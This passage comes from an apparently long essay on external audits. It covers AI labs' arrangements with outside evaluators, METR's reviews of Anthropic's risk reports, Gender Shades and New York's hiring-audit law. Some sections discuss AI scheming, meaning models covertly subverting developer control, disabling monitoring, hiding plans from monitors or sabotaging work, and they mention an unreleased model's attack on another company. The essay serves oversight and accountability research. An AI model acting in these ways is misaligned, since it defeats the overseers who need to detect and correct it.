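| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
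| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report, with no results on unreleased models |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. This makes sense if they discover a weakness that an attacker could use before OpenAI fixes it, but a long delay could make a finding obsolete.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The fourth organisation, Goodfire, will study how models work internally, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers debug their training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks more like contract work, and it does seem closer to consulting than independent review.

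Two of OpenAI's restrictions could matter a great deal. Under the first, Apollo can't publish anything it learns from talking to employees unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo can't find this in the logs and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo has to leave it out. The rule protects OpenAI from misunderstandings and gossip, but it also lets the company block testimony that nobody else can supply. Apollo can still say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

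The other restriction bars Transluce from publishing its results about unreleased models. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another unreleased model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but it couldn't tell the public. This seems too strict, because OpenAI could protect its trade secrets by redacting technical details without hiding that a model had behaved dangerously.

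Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it will publish which requests OpenAI approved or declined. It will also record its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. The two organisations intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027.

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. He is right about access, since OpenAI decides what each assessor needs. The pilots could still be a step towards the access Altman promised.

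Gyges (2026) criticises Anthropic's arrangement with METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms, which give it no veto and so answer part of his objection. But the comparison with bank supervisors is still misleading, because a bank can't make its supervisors leave.

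### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risks

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's review of that section came out in October but was done under older, weaker terms than those Anthropic had just announced. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

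METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The risk may therefore rise as models become more capable. For example, a model might be unable to carry out a long sabotage campaign because it makes careless mistakes that staff would notice. Its successor might make fewer mistakes, and the risk would then rise if the company trained and monitored it in the same way.

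METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The two organisations therefore agreed on the rating but not on how well Anthropic had supported it. They differed partly because of examples that Anthropic had included in the internal version but left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

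In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models improve much faster has less time to test each one and correct mistakes. Using extensive internal data, METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI to do the research.

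In August, the public risk report had stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The private version gave a central estimate just under two and stated that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The published statement was defensible, but it made an uncertain estimate close to two sound comfortably below it.

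On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the acceleration estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR share the assessment's main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

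In late November, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied in a letter dated 4 December that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

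Anthropic's reason is plausible, and revealing how to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But the redaction means the public has to trust METR's judgement on one of the most important questions about the company. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic, might be a good choice to repeat the review with the unredacted evidence.

The two reviews also suggest that a company's formal rights don't reliably predict how much it will remove. Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it, then removed most of the best evidence from the November review. The most likely explanation is that the November review depended much more on commercial secrets. If so, reviewers with the deepest access may often be able to show readers the least.

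### Testing a company's own claims

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators with an employee's access try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims and report the results publicly. The proposal concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

Apollo's pilot at OpenAI follows this approach with four claims. The table adds an example of evidence that would count against each one.

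| Claim | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' control | Training tasks that rewarded a model for evading a safeguard |
| Thorough testing does not lead models to attempt subversion | A test in which a model disables its monitoring |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A record of a model doing so while working for OpenAI's staff |
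| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt | An attempt with no trace of a plan in the model's written reasoning |

Stating the claims in advance makes it harder for a company to treat a favourable result on one subject as approval of everything else. It also means the evaluators know which records to ask for.

These claims are much easier to disprove than to confirm. A single clear case would refute the third claim. But if Apollo checked 10,000 of 10 million transcripts at random and found no attempts at subversion, the rest could still contain about 3,000. Evaluators are more likely to find attempts if they concentrate on the riskiest uses, such as agents with permission to change security settings.

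The approach also depends on who writes the claims. A developer could choose modest claims that it expects to meet, much as a company in Illinois could write an undemanding safety framework for its auditor to check. Apollo's four claims are ambitious enough to avoid this problem. In later assessments, evaluators should be able to add their own claims, especially about subjects the company would rather leave out. In the Hugging Face investigation, evaluators might have added the claim that OpenAI's safeguards would stop its agents from attacking another company.

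## Do outside assessments change anything?

An assessment has worked fully only if the reviewers found a problem that insiders had missed, the organisation fixed it, and people came to less harm as a result. Each step needs its own evidence. If Apollo disproves one of OpenAI's claims, nobody will be safer until OpenAI acts on the result. HireVue's audit led the company to close a gap in whose answers went to human reviewers, but HireVue published nothing on whether more minority candidates then got interviews.

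### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a vendor's adverse impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.82 in the year after an audit. If similar vendors that had no audit went from 0.71 to 0.79 in the same year, perhaps because they all switched to a better language model, the audit probably added only about 0.04 of the 0.12 increase.

Comparing a system's results before and after an audit can easily mislead. At the jobseekers' service in Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank sharply between 2017 and 2022. If a consultancy had audited the service in 2018, it could have claimed credit for the change. Companies may also call in an auditor after an unusually bad result. If bad luck caused part of that result, the next one will usually be better whatever the auditor does.

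A comparison group helps only if its members resemble the audited companies. Companies that volunteer for an audit are probably more willing to fix problems, so they might have improved more even without one. The best solution is to choose at random which companies are audited. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), a study of New York City's hiring law, cites an experiment that used random selection to test a change to pollution audits in India. Some factories went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. A regulator introducing AI audits gradually could learn a lot about their effects by choosing at random which companies go first.

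### Gender Shades and its follow-up

One of the best-documented responses to an AI audit followed Gender Shades, a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) that classified people in photographs as male or female. Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned men, so the researchers assembled a new set of photographs of members of parliament in which 44.6% of the faces were female and 46.4% were darker-skinned.

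MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* reports how often gender classification products made mistakes on 1,270 faces, split into four groups: darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The worst product misclassified more than one in three darker-skinned women, while random guessing would misclassify about half. The best product made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

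On 19 December 2017 the researchers privately sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times published the results 52 days later and named the companies. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

In August 2018 a follow-up study, *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test and added two companies. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest group error rates.

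| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

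The companies had not received the photographs, so they probably had not just tuned their software to pass. The repeat test also showed that IBM had reported a flattering figure. IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women was 3.5% on its own version of the test, but it had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. The error rate was 17.0% in the repeat test, which included every answer.

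Kairos and Amazon make a rough comparison group. Their gaps in August 2018 were about as wide as those of the named companies 15 months earlier, which suggests that the industry was not solving the problem by itself. But nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The researchers also chose them deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study.

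Still, the audit probably caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft mentioned it when they announced their new versions. All three companies also improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had drawn attention to, although that group had the most room for improvement.

It is much less clear that anyone came to less harm. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person, which is closer to what police use the technology for. When NIST later tested 189 algorithms on that second task, they wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also created a new problem while trying to fix the original one, by building a more varied collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them.

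In June 2020 IBM left the facial recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police, at least temporarily. Campaigners had used the Gender Shades audit to argue for limits on police use, but the companies acted during mass protests over racial justice, so the audit was at most one cause.

### What carries over to a confidential audit

Nobody had invited these researchers, and much of their influence came from publicity. Each company and its customers could see how the company compared with its rivals. A client that commissions a confidential audit faces none of that pressure, so it can learn that its error rate for one group is 30% and do nothing without losing business.

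The method is easier to copy. A commissioned reviewer can also break down results by combinations of characteristics, keep the test data secret and repeat the same test after the fix. Reviewers can set a similar deadline too. IBM learned of the problem about seven weeks before the public did. A contract could give a client 90 days to fix a serious finding before the reviewer reports it to the board or, if the law allows, to a regulator.

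Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, a commissioned reviewer may also see the training data and be able to tell the client why its software fails.

### What New York City's hiring law requires

Local Law 144 was meant to create this kind of public pressure. The city began enforcing it in July 2023, after two delays. An employer that skips the yearly bias audit, doesn't publish the results or fails to tell applicants about the tool can face a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

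The law sets no minimum for the adverse impact ratio. It relies on applicants avoiding employers with bad results and on employers wanting to avoid embarrassment or discrimination claims under other laws. An applicant who objects to the tool can ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer usually doesn't have to offer one.

An earlier version of the bill required vendors to audit their tools. In *For fair hiring in the AI age, regulate AI vendors*, an opinion piece in The Hill, a witness who had supported that version argues that employers could have used the results to choose between products. Wright and colleagues point out that the city has power over local employers but not over software companies based elsewhere. The change left employers responsible for auditing tools that they mostly rent, and neither they nor their auditors can usually see how the model works or what data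 it was trained on.

### How employers escape it

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer:

- relies on its score, ranking or similar output alone;
- gives that output more weight than any other factor;
- or uses it to overrule conclusions that people or other evidence have reached.

Under New York City's rules on automated hiring tools, an employer that rejects every applicant who scores below 60 on a CV-scoring tool must have the tool audited. An employer that tells recruiters to give the same tool's score as much weight as the applicant's experience doesn't need an audit, even if busy recruiters rarely interview anyone with a low score. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned, while the rules were still in draft, that they defined these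 tools too narrowly.

Employers decide for themselves whether the definition covers them, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their decision. An employer that has published no audit may be breaking the law, or it may not use such a tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't.

### What the published audits show

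In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, for up to 30 minutes each.

| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| **Total** | **391** | **18** | **13** |

The sample came mostly from employers that recruit Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students could also have missed notices that employers send only after someone applies. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

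Applicants would have struggled to use even the audits that existed. Employers put them in website footers, FAQs and downloadable files, often among unrelated legal notices. None of the reports contained enough explanation to help someone decide whether to apply.

The published results looked very good, with only nine of 386 adverse impact ratios below 0.8. Vendors may have repaired their tools before the auditors arrived, which would be a success for the law. But Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work*, and the interviews suggest instead that some companies withheld poor results. People in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and perhaps most, fell below 0.8. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

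Selective publication could easily produce such figures. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 get a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only two of the 40 do, the public sees 62 audits, and about 3% of them show a ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues cannot prove that employers published selectively, but they know of one that took down an audit showing low ratios for two groups.

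Employers have a financial reason not to publish their results. A single violation that lasts all year would cost at most $547,500 in city fines, while a published ratio of 0.7 could help applicants or a federal agency bring a much more expensive discrimination case. A lawyer might therefore reasonably advise a client to risk the fines.

The auditors' choices can also hide problems. They may leave out any racial or ethnic group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the published audits omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that auditors may also exclude particular periods, as long as they disclose this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data reliability among the problems they met when they built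 software to carry out these audits.

Groves and colleagues conclude that the law failed to create an effective auditing regime. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which took part in the research, says the law "resoundingly failed" and reports finding only about 20 employers in the city that had published an audit.

### How the city enforced it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection depended largely on complaints, but applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they wrote their paper, about five months after the law took effect.

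The State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 showed that the Department was missing many possible violations. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the Department had found one. Applicants most need the Department's help when employers neither disclose their use of AI nor post an audit, and a newsletter from the Comptroller, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the Department had particular trouble with those cases.

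Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Department handled complaints inconsistently, kept incomplete records and did not review bias audits adequately. The Department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations.

Better enforcement should produce more audits, but under the current definition an employer could still avoid one by giving the score slightly less weight on paper. Wright and colleagues propose covering any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to publish their audits in one central place. They also suggest a minimum ratio, even an arbitrary one. Together these changes would let outsiders see which employers were missing and whether ratios improved over time.

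### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of definition. Its yearly audits, compulsory since 2024, cover online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025). A platform can't get out of an audit by describing its algorithm differently, so a missing audit is easy to spot.

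If the audit result is not fully positive, the Act also requires the platform to set out within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. The platform may refuse a recommendation, but it has to give its reasons and describe any alternative. These rules are stronger than New York's, and they leave a record that regulators can check.

A written plan still isn't evidence that an algorithm has become less harmful. To find out, researchers would have to measure the same harm repeatedly, such as how often a video platform recommends extreme diets to teenagers, and compare platforms just above the size threshold with others just below it. Few platforms are near that size, so even a careful comparison might miss a modest effect.

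### The case that audits rarely lead to accountability

Birhane and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, compared audits by regulators, journalists, academics, campaign groups, law firms and consultancies, and found that only some led to accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) summarises their argument that, besides measuring a system, auditors need to know why they are assessing it and what they want the assessment to achieve. A poor audit can do harm by reinforcing existing inequalities of power or by giving a company material for audit-washing.

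New York's experience fits this argument well. The law specified a calculation in detail but not what anyone should do with the answer.

One reply is that audits outside universities often have consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* gives the example of Britain's Information Commissioner, who fined TikTok in 2023 for misusing children's data. The Commissioner could do this because the office has the legal power to impose fines, whereas a consultancy with the same evidence could only have written a report. The example therefore supports Birhane and colleagues' view that an audit's effect depends on the institution behind it.

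Wright and colleagues make a more modest case for audits that find nothing dramatic. They think New York's law is most likely to help by making employers pause, measure their results and discuss whether they need the tool at all. One employer told them that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, but this may not have reduced discrimination. The law doesn't require audits of human recruiters, and if those who took over were more biased than the software, applicants are worse off.

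### What else has to be in place

In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology cited New York's law as an audit requirement that appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It warned that badly designed assessments could miss the main sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen, who directs the Center's AI Governance Lab and used to work on responsible AI at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools" and named four such tools. The table compares these tools, and the Center's point about scope, with the two best-studied cases.

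| Condition | Gender Shades | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for measurement | The same photographs and error rates for every company | The same ratio for everyone, but auditors can combine different jobs and leave out small groups |
| A way to tell outsiders about failures | A private warning, then publication with names | Each employer posts its own results, and some post nothing |
| A duty to fix problems | None | None |
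| Clear responsibility | Each company controlled the product it had to fix | The employer needs the audit, but the vendor controls the tool |
| A scope that covers the worst harms | Covered guessing sex, but not matching faces | Covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability |

Gender Shades led companies to make fixes they had no duty to make. Publicity was probably enough because customers could compare the companies, and because the fixes made the products more accurate overall. Publicity is less likely to work when a fix makes a product worse for its buyers. British police, for example, went back to a more biased setting on their facial recognition software because the fairer one gave them fewer leads. Publicity also can't help when the audit is confidential. A duty to fix serious problems matters most in these cases.

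That duty would have to come with compulsory publication, or at least a report to a regulator. If New York simply banned tools with a ratio below 0.8, employers would have even more reason to hide a bad audit or claim they didn't need one. They could also aim for exactly 0.8. The EU's rule that a platform must act or explain itself looks like a sensible first step where there is no agreed minimum standard yet.

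Frontier AI companies now have capable reviewers, but most of the other conditions are missing. METR could tell the public that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate, but it could not make Anthropic improve the report or delay a model. Rubio-Licht argues that a company whose model fails an assessment should have to make the model safe or not release it. This rule would give reviewers real influence, but it would need a standard for failure that companies could not set themselves.

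Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports the Center for Democracy and Technology's concern that the industry's proposals mostly target catastrophic risks and may miss harms to civil rights. A reviewer looking for sabotage inside Anthropic or OpenAI is unlikely to notice that an employer has used the company's model to build a tool that rejects older applicants, so someone still has to audit that tool where the employer uses it.
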